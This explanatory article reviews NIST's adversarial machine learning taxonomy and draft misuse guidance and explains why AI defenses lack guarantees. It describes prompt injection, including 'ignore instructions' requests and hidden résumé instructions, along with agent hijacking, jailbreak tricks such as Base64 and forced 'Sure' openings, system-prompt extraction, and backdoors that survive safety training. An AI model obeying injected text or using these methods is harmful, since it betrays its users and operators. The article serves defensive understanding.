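# NIST guidance on the limits of defenses against adversarial machine learning and AI misuse

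## What are the two NIST documents, and what force do they have?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the United States government's measurement and standards laboratory. Two of its publications on artificial intelligence address attacks on AI systems and the use of those systems to do harm. Both acknowledge that the available defenses are incomplete, brittle or without guarantees. AI 100-2 catalogues attacks and defenses, and its current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). AI 800-1 is draft advice for developers of powerful models, and its latest version is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST, 2025). The caveats about defenses have drawn more attention than most of the other material in the two documents.

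NIST, which published both documents, describes itself as a non-regulatory agency within the Department of Commerce. It cannot fine an AI company or order a model off the market, so its influence depends on others choosing to use its work. Congress told it to develop a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide that both documents cite. NIST tells readers of the framework's companion playbook that they may borrow "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as they like.

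### Where the attacks fall in a model's life

A machine learning model learns its behavior from data. During training, a developer feeds examples, often with the right answers attached, to an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. During deployment, people send the trained model new inputs, or queries, and it returns a prediction or, if it is a generative model such as a chatbot, text or images. A large language model is trained in several rounds before the public can send it a prompt, first on large amounts of text and later on examples that teach it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

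Vassilev and colleagues define adversarial machine learning as the study of attacks that exploit this statistical, data-based way of working. They leave ordinary computer crimes against AI systems, such as stealing a server password, to other taxonomies.

Poisoning takes place during training. In an early case from 2008, researchers wrote spam emails full of words found in legitimate mail and let a spam filter train on them. The filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block genuine messages. A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning. In the first published backdoor attack, BadNets (2017), the attackers pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to a class of the attackers' choice. The model learned to associate the patch with that class, so it later gave the attackers' label to any image with the patch. The attacker needs access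 to the training data to plant the patch, and to the deployed model's inputs to show it.

Evasion leaves the training alone and works on a single input. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an image that it classifies correctly, and *t* for the wrong label that the attacker wants. In the formulation that Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2013, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that produces the wrong answer:

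minimize ‖δ‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*

Here ‖δ‖₂ measures the size of the change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and δ can be so small that a person sees no difference. The change can also be physical. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs, and a sign classifier misread them.

How an attacker solves this problem depends on what they know. An attacker with full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack) can compute which way to push each pixel. An attacker who can only send queries (a black-box attack) has to estimate, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attack is adaptive when the attacker knows which defense is in place and designs the attack to get around it. A defense that stops earlier attacks may fail against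 an adaptive one.

Attackers can also use queries to learn information the owner wants to keep private. A model tends to have a lower loss on records it was trained on, so an attacker who finds an unusually low loss on a person's record can infer that the record was in the training set. If the training set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, being in it is alone enough to reveal the person's diagnosis.

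Language models can be attacked through plain text because the operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents the model reads all reach it as one stream of words. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the user supplies the text, for example when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions and print them out. It is indirect when the text is in material the model reads for someone else, as when a job applicant hides an instruction in his résumé to rank him first and an employer's screening model reads it. If the model can also use tools, such as sending email or running programs, indirect injection can make it carry out the attacker's task with the victim's permissions, which is called agent hijacking.

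A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues describe one in which the attacker draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The chatbot answers the request, though it refuses the same request when the word appears in plain English.

### Attacks on a system and misuse of one

In most of these cases the victim is the system's owner or one of its users, but in misuse the user is the adversary. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent wants the model to work as well as possible, and the people at risk are third parties who may never have used the system. Improving the model's accuracy helps against many kinds of failure but makes this problem worse.

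A jailbreak is a technical attack on a model's safeguards, and it is often the step that makes misuse possible. Vassilev and colleagues therefore add "misuse violations" to the attacker's aims for generative AI, alongside the older aims of disrupting a system, corrupting its output and extracting private information. The only type of attack they list under misuse violations is prompt injection. Misuse can also happen without an attack, if the developer never taught the model to refuse or if the harmful request looks innocent, so AI 800-1 also covers what a catalogue of attacks does not, including whether a model could help a malicious person in the first place and what its developer should do about it before release.

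### Empirical and certified defenses

Both documents discuss defenses, which AI 100-2 calls "mitigations" and AI 800-1 calls "safeguards." A distinction from the research literature underlies the caveats in each.

An empirical defense is one that people adopt because it has worked in tests. The standard example is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current model and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. The resulting model resists attacks like those it was trained on. The evidence for this is that testers mostly failed to break it, but a more inventive tester might still succeed.

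A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that it holds against a stated class of attacks. The best-known example is randomized smoothing. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change δ to the original image can alter the result as long as its size, measured by the L2 norm ‖δ‖₂, is below a certain limit. This limit grows with the margin. The guarantee covers even attacks not yet invented, provided they stay within the limit. It does not cover larger changes, such as a sticker over a tenth of a road sign, and a proof about pixel distances does not apply to reworded prompts. Most of the defenses that Vassilev and colleagues catalogue are empirical, with no such proof.

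### AI 100-2 and its disclaimer

NIST released a first draft of AI 100-2 for comment in March 2023 and the finished version in January 2024. The finished version is numbered E2023, so citations may give either year. A revised edition, E2025, followed on 24 March 2025, as National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reported. Its authors are Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of the technology company Cisco, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, which was then part of NIST. A week later NIST issued a new file with corrected affiliations, after a round of company acquisitions and institutional renamings.

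The stated purpose of AI 100-2 is to provide a common vocabulary for later standards and practice guides. It draws on a large literature review, conversations with experts and its authors' own research. Its caveats therefore come mostly from other people's published experiments and are only as strong as those experiments. AI 100-2 does not recommend a level of acceptable risk, on the ground that this depends too much on the application. A hospital can use it to learn a defense's known weaknesses, but must decide for itself whether to deploy the system.

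The documents are explicit about their legal standing. A footnote explains that words such as "guidance" refer to material for voluntary use, that the text sets no legal standard and imposes no legal duty, and that nobody can rely on it as a legal defense. A company therefore breaks no law by ignoring AI 100-2, and one that suffers a breach after following every recommendation cannot claim that the document shields it from liability.

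Despite the footnote, others could give the text more force than NIST did. An agency could write one of the text's recommendations into a contract, which would bind the supplier, and a litigant could cite the caveats as evidence of what competent engineers knew in 2025.

### AI 800-1 and Executive Order 14110

AI 800-1 originated in Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023. In section 4.1(a)(ii), he directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines to help developers carry out red teaming, which is structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail as an adversary would. The guidelines were to cover, in particular, the assessment and management of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, can be used in many contexts, and perform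 well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception.

NIST adopted the definition but narrowed the scope. AI 800-1 covers deliberate misuse by people, not accidental harms. That misuse includes child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as well as weapons and hacking. The document addresses marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what a malicious person could already do without it. It is written mainly for companies that first develop models, with shorter advice for cloud providers, app stores and others further along the supply chain.

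The US AI Safety Institute published the first draft in July 2024 and took comments from more than 70 experts. The second draft came out on 15 January 2025 and was open for comment until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Five days after its release, President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the draft. The draft still had other bases, since NIST had also cited the National AI Initiative Act, an act of Congress that a president cannot revoke, and a national security memorandum of October 2024.

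AI 800-1 has even less formal force than AI 100-2. Its guidelines are voluntary, and organizations may meet its objectives in whatever way "they deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risks. It is also a draft, and its wording was open to change. A quotation from it is good evidence of what the government's AI testers thought about safeguards in January 2025, but weaker evidence of a settled NIST position.

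### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The body that wrote AI 800-1 has since changed its name twice. The Biden administration set it up inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, and on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", though the institute's guidelines had always been voluntary.

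The center's new name dropped the word "Safety", but much of its work continued. The U.S. Department of Commerce kept it within NIST and assigned it to develop guidelines for the security of AI systems, make voluntary agreements with developers, and run unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The appendices of AI 800-1 cover largely the same risks. The center also received newer tasks related to competition, which were to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries and represent American interests against "burdensome" regulation abroad.

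On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to the full text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers exactly the technologies that a federal statute already defines as artificial intelligence. A spam filter can therefore count as super intelligence for official purposes, though researchers ordinarily use "superintelligence" for a machine that far surpasses human minds. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

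CAISI has accordingly become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks in nearly the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The consortium of companies and universities that advises NIST has also been renamed. It started as the AI Safety Institute's consortium, dropped "safety" in May 2026, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported, and now appears in ExecutiveGov's coverage as the NIST SI Consortium. NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* in early October 2026, and uses "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation" there to mean the training and testing of AI models. Agencies do not have to alter historical documents,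 so AI 100-2 and AI 800-1 can keep their titles and wording.

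## What does the adversarial machine learning report say defenses can and cannot do?

In the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues describe each class of attack, then its known defenses and their weaknesses. They treat predictive systems, which sort or score inputs, separately from generative ones. Researchers have worked longer on defenses for predictive systems, and a few of those defenses come with proofs. The report gives no defense with a proof for prompt attacks on generative systems.

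### Evasion

Evasion research has a long record of defenses that passed their developers' own tests but failed against stronger attacks from other researchers. Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies to support this judgment.

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples. A detector looks for signs that an image has been altered, so that the system can decline to answer. An attacker who knows about a detector can treat it as a second model and search for one change δ that fools both. Florian Tramèr later showed that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

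Other defenses hid the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. A defender can do this by adding a step that passes no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published an attack on such defenses. The attacker runs the image through the defended model as usual, then gets a usable gradient by replacing the added step with a smooth approximation in the backward calculation. According to the 2023 draft of AI 100-2, this technique defeated seven defenses.

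In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues described how to build adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defense, and used them to break 13 published defenses. They urged researchers to test each new defense this way instead of only running well-known attacks against it. Such successful attacks show that a defense's original test results were poor evidence that it would hold. The figures of 10, seven and 13 are not a failure rate, because the attackers chose their targets.

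Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defense that have proved resilient so far: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification.

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training process. Write θ for the model's parameters, *y* for the correct label of image *x*, *L* for the loss, and *r* for the largest change the defender wants to resist. In the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it, the developer solves

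minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ *r* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

The inner part finds the most damaging change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it. For large networks, developers approximate the inner part with an attack such as projected gradient descent, which moves the image in small steps in the direction that hurts the model most and pulls it back within the limit *r* after each step. The model's resistance therefore depends on the strength of this attack. Running the attack throughout training takes a lot of computation, and the finished model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images. For models that take in text, images and sound together, Vassilev and colleagues warn that the computation may become prohibitive, because there are many more combinations to train on.

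Randomized smoothing classifies an image by taking a vote over many noisy copies of it. It gives a proof that changes up to a certain size won't alter the result, and it works on classifiers trained on datasets as large as ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. However, it typically certifies only some of the images in a test set, and how many depends on the size of the change the defender wants to rule out, the model and its training data. It also lowers accuracy.

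Formal verification proves properties of the network itself. Reluplex, an early system, turns the network's arithmetic into a set of constraints and uses a solver to check whether any input in a given region produces a different label. If none can, the network is safe in that region. AI2 passes the whole region through the network at once, using a simplified shape that is guaranteed to contain every true output. It is faster, but it can fail to prove a true property because the shape is too loose. Both approaches scale poorly to large networks and support only some arithmetic operations. Industries such as avionics have used formal methods for decades but, because of the cost, mainly where regulators require them.

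All three defenses trade accuracy against robustness, and Vassilev and colleagues describe building a model that has both as an open problem. Their real-world cases also show that attackers often do not use mathematical optimization. In one study, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. Their creators had cropped, masked or blurred images instead. Cropping can change most of an image's pixels, which is more than a smoothing proof covers.

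### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning that lowers a model's accuracy across the board is the easiest kind to notice, because ordinary monitoring detects the drop. By then the model may be in use, so developers try to clean the training data first. One early method adds each example in turn and discards it if the model's accuracy falls. Another approach trains several models on different parts of the data and combines their predictions by voting.

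Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers only on a few inputs the attacker chooses, so it is hard to detect from overall accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". They suggest access controls on training data, records of where the data came from, and differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the model, but it somewhat reduces accuracy.

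The literature on backdoors is larger, but many defenses rely on the backdoor resembling early ones. NeuralCleanse, for instance, searches for a pattern that reliably sends test images to the wrong class, and assumes the trigger is always in the same place. Attackers have since built triggers that change position, spread across the whole image, or consist of ordinary objects such as sunglasses. Methods that look for odd clusters in the training data work when the attacker has poisoned a large share of it, but do worse against stealthy attacks. Giorgio Severi and colleagues found two of these methods ineffective on malware classifiers when the poisoned files had correct labels. Another method trains a second classifier to recognize backdoored models, but the defender must first train thousands of models as examples.

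Some defenses provably withstand a limited number of poisoned training examples. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models vote for one label and 30 for another. Each poisoned example can corrupt only the model trained on its part, so an attacker needs at least 20 poisoned examples to force even a tie. However, each model learns from only about a hundredth of the data. Vassilev and colleagues find such results encouraging but say more research is needed to apply them to models as large as today's language models.

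In federated learning, many participants, such as hospitals, train a shared model by sending updates, rather than their data, to a central server. The server can discard updates that look abnormal, but an attacker can constrain a malicious update to look normal. Limiting the size of each update helps only partly and usually reduces the model's accuracy.

### Privacy

Differential privacy has the firmest guarantee of any defense in AI 100-2. Its pure form compares two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one person's record. An algorithm *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

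P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

With ε = 0.1, including a person's record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, so an attacker who sees the result learns almost nothing about whether the person was in the data. The developer achieves this by adding random noise, which lowers the model's accuracy.

To keep their results useful, organizations often choose a large ε. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US Census release, which used ε = 19.61. In the formula above, that value allows a factor of about 330 million, which is a very weak guarantee. The formula describes the worst case, and the true leakage may be far lower. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend audits, in which testers plant unusual, easily recognized records (canaries) in the training data and check whether the model reveals them. An audit establishes only a minimum for the leakage, since a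 better attack might extract more.

Differential privacy protects only the training records. It does not stop someone from copying the model through repeated queries, and several studies found it ineffective at hiding general facts about the training set, such as the proportion of people with a sensitive characteristic. The model's owner can limit queries or watch for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers can get around both measures.

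### Supply chain

Most organizations build their AI systems from datasets they download, often as lists of links to other people's websites, and models that other companies have trained. An attacker can buy an expired web domain on such a list and replace its contents. A simple defense is for the dataset's publisher to include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, so that anyone who downloads the file can check that the two match. This catches later substitutions, but not material that was malicious when the publisher made the list. Vassilev and colleagues say that finding poisoned data in a very large collection may be very difficult.

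Models are harder to check than open-source software, because programmers can often read through source code for faults but cannot read a model's parameters in the same way. Researchers have found backdoors that survived further training by the customer, and others that survived safety training. Many organizations also store a model's numbers at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. One study showed how to make a model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful at lower precision, so tests on the original would miss the problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe robustness to poisoned models from suppliers as a "critical open problem".

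### Prompt attacks and agents

Developers defend against direct prompting mainly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons why this fails. First, refusal competes with other things the model has learned to do, such as following instructions, so an attacker can tell the model to begin its answer with "Sure" or to avoid the usual words of refusal. Second, safety training covers fewer kinds of text than the rest of training does. A model may understand a request in a less common language or in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, without having learned to refuse it in that form. Attackers can also compute jailbreaks on a model whose parameters are public, and these sometimes work on models whose parameters are secret.

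Once a model is in use, developers can add further defenses, such as marking off the user's text from the operator's instructions or rewording each prompt before the model processes it. SmoothLLM, a method based on randomized smoothing, runs the model on several slightly altered copies of a prompt and combines the answers. The extra runs cost money, and the answers may get worse. Operators can also log activity and ban abusive users. The operator's instructions are also hard to keep secret. With a few fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat the whole conversation, researchers recovered more than 60 percent of the hidden prompts for some models and datasets. After surveying these defenses, Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current models "remain highly vulnerable" to direct prompt injection.

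Vassilev and colleagues compare indirect prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases in which an attacker types commands into a web form field meant for a name or address. Developers train models to give some sources priority over others, filter instructions out of web pages and documents, or label outside text as untrusted. An attacker can still encode an instruction, hide it in an invisible part of a page, or plant a short instruction that sends the model to a second page containing the rest.

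The 2025 edition's two paragraphs on agents offer no main defense against agent hijacking, because security research on agents is at an early stage.

| Attack class | Main defenses | Cost | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Adversarial training, randomized smoothing, formal verification | Lower accuracy, more computing | Larger or different changes; verification of large networks |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Data cleaning, trigger searches, voting among models | Lower accuracy, many extra models | Stealthy poison, moving triggers |
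| Privacy | Differential privacy, audits | Lower accuracy | Loose settings, copying of the model |
| Supply chain | File hashes, records of origin, scanning | Checks on each supplier | Backdoors in a model's parameters |
| Direct prompting | Refusal training, detectors, monitoring | Extra runs, poorer answers | Disguised requests |
| Indirect prompt injection | Ranking of sources, filters, labels on outside text | Extra processing | Hidden or encoded instructions |
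| Agents | None established | Unknown | The same prompt attacks, with real actions |

### What a test can tell the buyer of a defense

Vassilev and colleagues say that test results for evasion and poisoning defenses are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. For example, a defense that blocks 90 percent of weak attacks may be worse than one that blocks 60 percent of strong ones. Even on the same test, one defense may be more robust and the other more accurate, so that neither is simply better. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure both properties together and plot them against each other.

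A defense also has to withstand attacks that do not exist yet. Because no one can test against those attacks, the people who propose a defense usually try hard to break it themselves. This takes a great deal of time and gives them reason to stop early, so many new defenses look powerful until someone else attacks them.

For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers could do "with more time, resourcing, or luck". The results of a red team with two weeks and a fixed budget are a lower bound on what a determined group could do. They also become outdated as new attacks appear and developers change their models. Vassilev and colleagues recommend continuing the tests after release.

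Many detectors are themselves language models, prompted or trained to flag harmful requests and answers. A detector built from a model similar to the chatbot's may miss the same disguised prompts that fool the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot gives in to 10 percent of attack prompts and the detector misses 10 percent of them. If the two fail independently, 1 percent of attacks get through. If they fail on the same prompts, 10 percent get through and the detector adds nothing. Measuring the two rates separately and multiplying them therefore overstates the protection when failures are correlated. Vassilev and colleagues warn of such correlated failures and add that attackers can also target the detector directly, but they still regard detectors as a useful extra layer.

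According to the report, testing is still worthwhile because it can close off many routes and make an attack take more effort than most attackers will spend. This is weaker than a guarantee. It may deter a casual attacker but be of little use against an intelligence service.

### Treating the model as untrusted

The most useful advice in AI 100-2 is to assume that a model "can and will produce malicious output" if malicious people can reach it, and to design the system around it to limit the damage. Vassilev and colleagues give versions of this advice for third-party models, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection.

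For example, if an email and calendar assistant uses one model that reads every message and can also send mail, a hidden instruction in a stranger's message could make it forward the whole inbox. A safer design uses two models. The first reads the message but has no tools, and can only fill in a form with the sender's name and a proposed meeting time. The second can change the calendar but sees only the form. An instruction to forward the inbox now reaches a model that cannot send anything. Vassilev and colleagues describe both the use of models with different permissions and the use of narrow, well-defined interfaces to outside data.

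The protection does not depend on either model recognizing the attack, so the failures of detectors and refusal training matter much less. It is still incomplete, because the stranger can lie about the meeting time. The assistant can also do less for its owner than one that may read and send freely. Vassilev and colleagues say only that designers "may" or "can" build systems this way. They never say that a designer should not connect an exposed model to sensitive data.

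The approach also does little to prevent misuse. When a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon, the harm is in the answer itself, so taking away the chatbot's tools does not help. Vassilev and colleagues discuss other measures, each with a weakness. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, but this may make the model worse at recognizing harmful content. They can try to make a trained model "unlearn" the material, but researchers have extracted supposedly unlearned data. They can add a hidden statistical mark (a watermark) to a model's output so that others can trace it, but attackers have had high success rates in removing such marks.

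### How the caveat changed from 2023 to 2025

Apostol Vassilev and Alina Oprea had already included this caveat in the public draft of March 2023, where they wrote that defenses "tend to be empirical in nature". But they also promised to discuss defenses "that have withstood the test of time", and wrote that the cycle of publishing and breaking evasion defenses "appears to iterate in perpetuity".

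In the final version, published in January 2024, Vassilev and colleagues changed the first phrase to "empirical and limited in nature" and removed the words about the test of time from their introduction. They also mentioned new mathematical proofs, known as impossibility results, that some widely used kinds of defense can never be fully effective.

In NIST's announcement of 4 January 2024, Vassilev said that available defenses "currently lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks". This is the best-known wording on the subject, but it does not appear in AI 100-2 and should be credited to Vassilev or the announcement. His view carries weight because he co-authored the taxonomy. Still, the quotation is one scientist's summary in a news release, whereas the taxonomy went through public comment before publication.

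In the announcement, Vassilev also said that securing AI algorithms involves theoretical problems that nobody has solved, and added, "If anyone says differently, they are selling snake oil." The remark applies to claims that these problems have been solved, not to companies that sell a partial defense and describe it as partial. NIST also wrote that no foolproof method exists and advised developers and users to be wary of anyone who claims to have one. It partly blamed the size of training datasets, which are too large for people to monitor and filter. That explains why poisoning is hard to prevent, but not why evasion is, because an evasion attacker does not tamper with the training data.

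In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues still describe defenses as "empirical and limited in nature" and add that many of them may fail as attackers learn more. They drop the remark about perpetual iteration but express the same judgment in milder words. The 2025 edition also has sections on evaluation, agents and risk management that are not in the 2024 table of contents. In the risk management section, they say organizations with potentially harmful models may need measures beyond adversarial testing.

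NIST's announcements became plainer over the same period. The March 2025 announcement says that AI technologies "remain vulnerable to attacks" and mentions the limitations of "some existing" defenses, but it does not warn about false claims. NIST also said it planned to update the document every year. The 2025 edition gives no reason to think that confidence in defenses had grown since 2024, though the two announcements alone might suggest it.

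The report's contrast between machine learning and cryptography is imprecise in every edition. Vassilev and colleagues describe cryptographic algorithms as secure "in an information-theoretic sense", which strictly means secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Most everyday encryption does not meet that standard, because it relies on problems that no one knows how to solve quickly. The 2025 edition softens the claim, saying that cryptography "often" relies on information-theoretically secure algorithms and defining them as provably secure under certain conditions. The contrast still holds, since cryptographers can usually state exactly what they assume and what follows from it, while developers of most AI defenses cannot.

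### Overlapping categories and the missing risk threshold

The taxonomy can be criticized for its overlapping categories. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, and the index lists prompt injection under four goals: disrupting a system, corrupting its output, taking private information and enabling misuse. Indirect prompt injection appears under three of these. Model poisoning has three identification numbers, depending on where it occurs and its goal. Vassilev and colleagues say they repeat some attacks because the same technique can serve different goals.

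That is a fair reason, and the repetition does little harm to someone choosing a defense, because the report organizes defenses by technique rather than by goal. It matters more to someone counting attacks. If one company files a stolen email under prompt injection and another files it under privacy compromise, their totals will not match, which weakens the common vocabulary NIST wanted to provide. The index also has gaps. It has no entry for fine-tuning circumvention, in which an attacker retrains a model to remove its refusals, although the report's diagram of attacks on generative AI includes it.

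In 2024 NIST listed "abuse" as a type of attack on generative AI, and its announcement explained the term as planting false information in a source that the system later reads. In 2025 NIST also changed the label, replacing "abuse" with "misuse" in its list of attackers' goals. "Misuse" means getting around the restrictions that an owner has placed on a model, so anyone comparing incident records from the two years has to account for the different definitions.

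The other complaint is that AI 100-2 sets no acceptable level of risk. All three versions explain that risk tolerance is "highly contextual". A spam filter that one message in a hundred can fool is a nuisance, but a road-sign classifier with the same error rate could kill people. Vassilev and colleagues also note that there is usually no mathematically best balance between accuracy and robustness, so the choice depends on how the system is used.

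This is a good reason not to publish a single number, but a weaker reason for leaving out a method of choosing one. Vassilev and colleagues write that the taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how organizations should decide whether to develop and use AI systems, given what is known about attacks and defenses. They refer readers to NIST's risk management framework and its draft guidance on misuse. A company can therefore read the whole catalogue of weaknesses, declare the remaining risk acceptable and still be consistent with the document. The closest they come to a minimum standard is a sentence in the discussion of theoretical limits, which calls for appropriate defenses before AI systems go into "critical domains". They do not specify which domains are critical or which defenses are appropriate.

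## Why do the defenses come without guarantees?

Vassilev and colleagues explain the lack of guarantees by comparing these defenses with cryptography, where designers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions. With the one-time pad, for example, the sender adds a random key to the message, character by character, and the receiver subtracts it. If the key is truly random, as long as the message and never reused, then for every possible message there is an equally likely key that would produce the intercepted text. Even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power therefore learns nothing about the message except its length.

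Proving that a defense works requires an exact definition of what the attacker may do and what counts as success. A cipher designer can supply both. An attack on a road-sign classifier succeeds if a picture still looks like a stop sign to a person but the model labels it as something else, and nobody has a formula for "looks like a stop sign". An attack on a chatbot succeeds if the answer is harmful, which is even harder to define. Researchers therefore prove what they can about a precise substitute, such as a limit on the total change in pixel values.

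### The randomized smoothing certificate

Randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies, has a guarantee of this kind. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far it extends. Write σ for the strength of the Gaussian noise, pA for the probability that the model gives its most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB for the probability of the runner-up. No change δ can alter the result of the vote as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than

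R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.33 for 0.99 and about −2.33 for 0.01.

The proof is easiest to follow when there are only two possible answers. Adding δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The defender knows only that the model answers correctly on a share pA of the original cloud, so the proof has to cover the worst model that fits this fact, the one whose errors lie where the shifted cloud will land. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst model divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Only the distance along δ then matters, and after the shift the share of correct answers is

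Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

The vote stays correct as long as this share is above one half, that is, when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). This is the general formula with pB = 1 − pA. The argument does not depend on the model's inner workings, so it applies to networks of any size.

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, and each color value is on a scale from 0 to 1, then R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by at most 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003. Screens usually divide the scale into 255 brightness steps, so 0.003 is about three quarters of one step.

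An attacker may also concentrate the change. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by all 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The guarantee holds for changes within the limit, but not for a sticker that covers a tenth of the image and shifts every value under it by 100 steps. That change has a size of about 48, some 40 times the limit.

The theorem also establishes only that the answer will not change, not that it is correct. The defender cannot compute pA exactly for a neural network and has to estimate it from many noisy copies of the input. The certificate therefore holds with a probability that the defender can bring as close to 1 as desired by taking more samples, but never with certainty.

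Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, where random guessing is right 0.1 percent of the time. For each size of change, they counted the images that the model classified correctly and could certify (the figures are approximate).

| Noise σ | Size of change covered | Correct and certified | Correct on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
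| 0.50 | 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Stronger noise raises σ in the formula but makes the images harder to recognize, which lowers pA. A better underlying model helps. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) added adversarial training to the method and raised the certified share at size 0.5 from 49 to 56 percent. A cleverer proof from the same facts would not help, because Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any change larger than R, some model with the same pA and pB would change its answer. Further progress has to come from better models, more knowledge about the model, or other kinds of noise. Some researchers have developed noise that protects regions of a different shape, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), while others have proved negative results about the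 method.

### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Vassilev and colleagues find that every leading defense against evasion makes the model do worse on ordinary images, as the last column of the table shows. The more change the model has to withstand, the worse it does on them.

In an invented example, a classifier that identifies stop signs can use one strong clue, the sign's overall shape, which is right 90 percent of the time and which an attacker cannot alter. It can also use 100 faint clues in the texture of the image. Each faint clue averages +0.3 for a stop sign and −0.3 for any other sign, with random variation of about 1. A faint clue is of little use alone, but the average of all 100 varies by only about 0.1, so it falls on the correct side of zero about 99.9 percent of the time. A developer who cares only about accuracy will train a model that relies on the faint clues.

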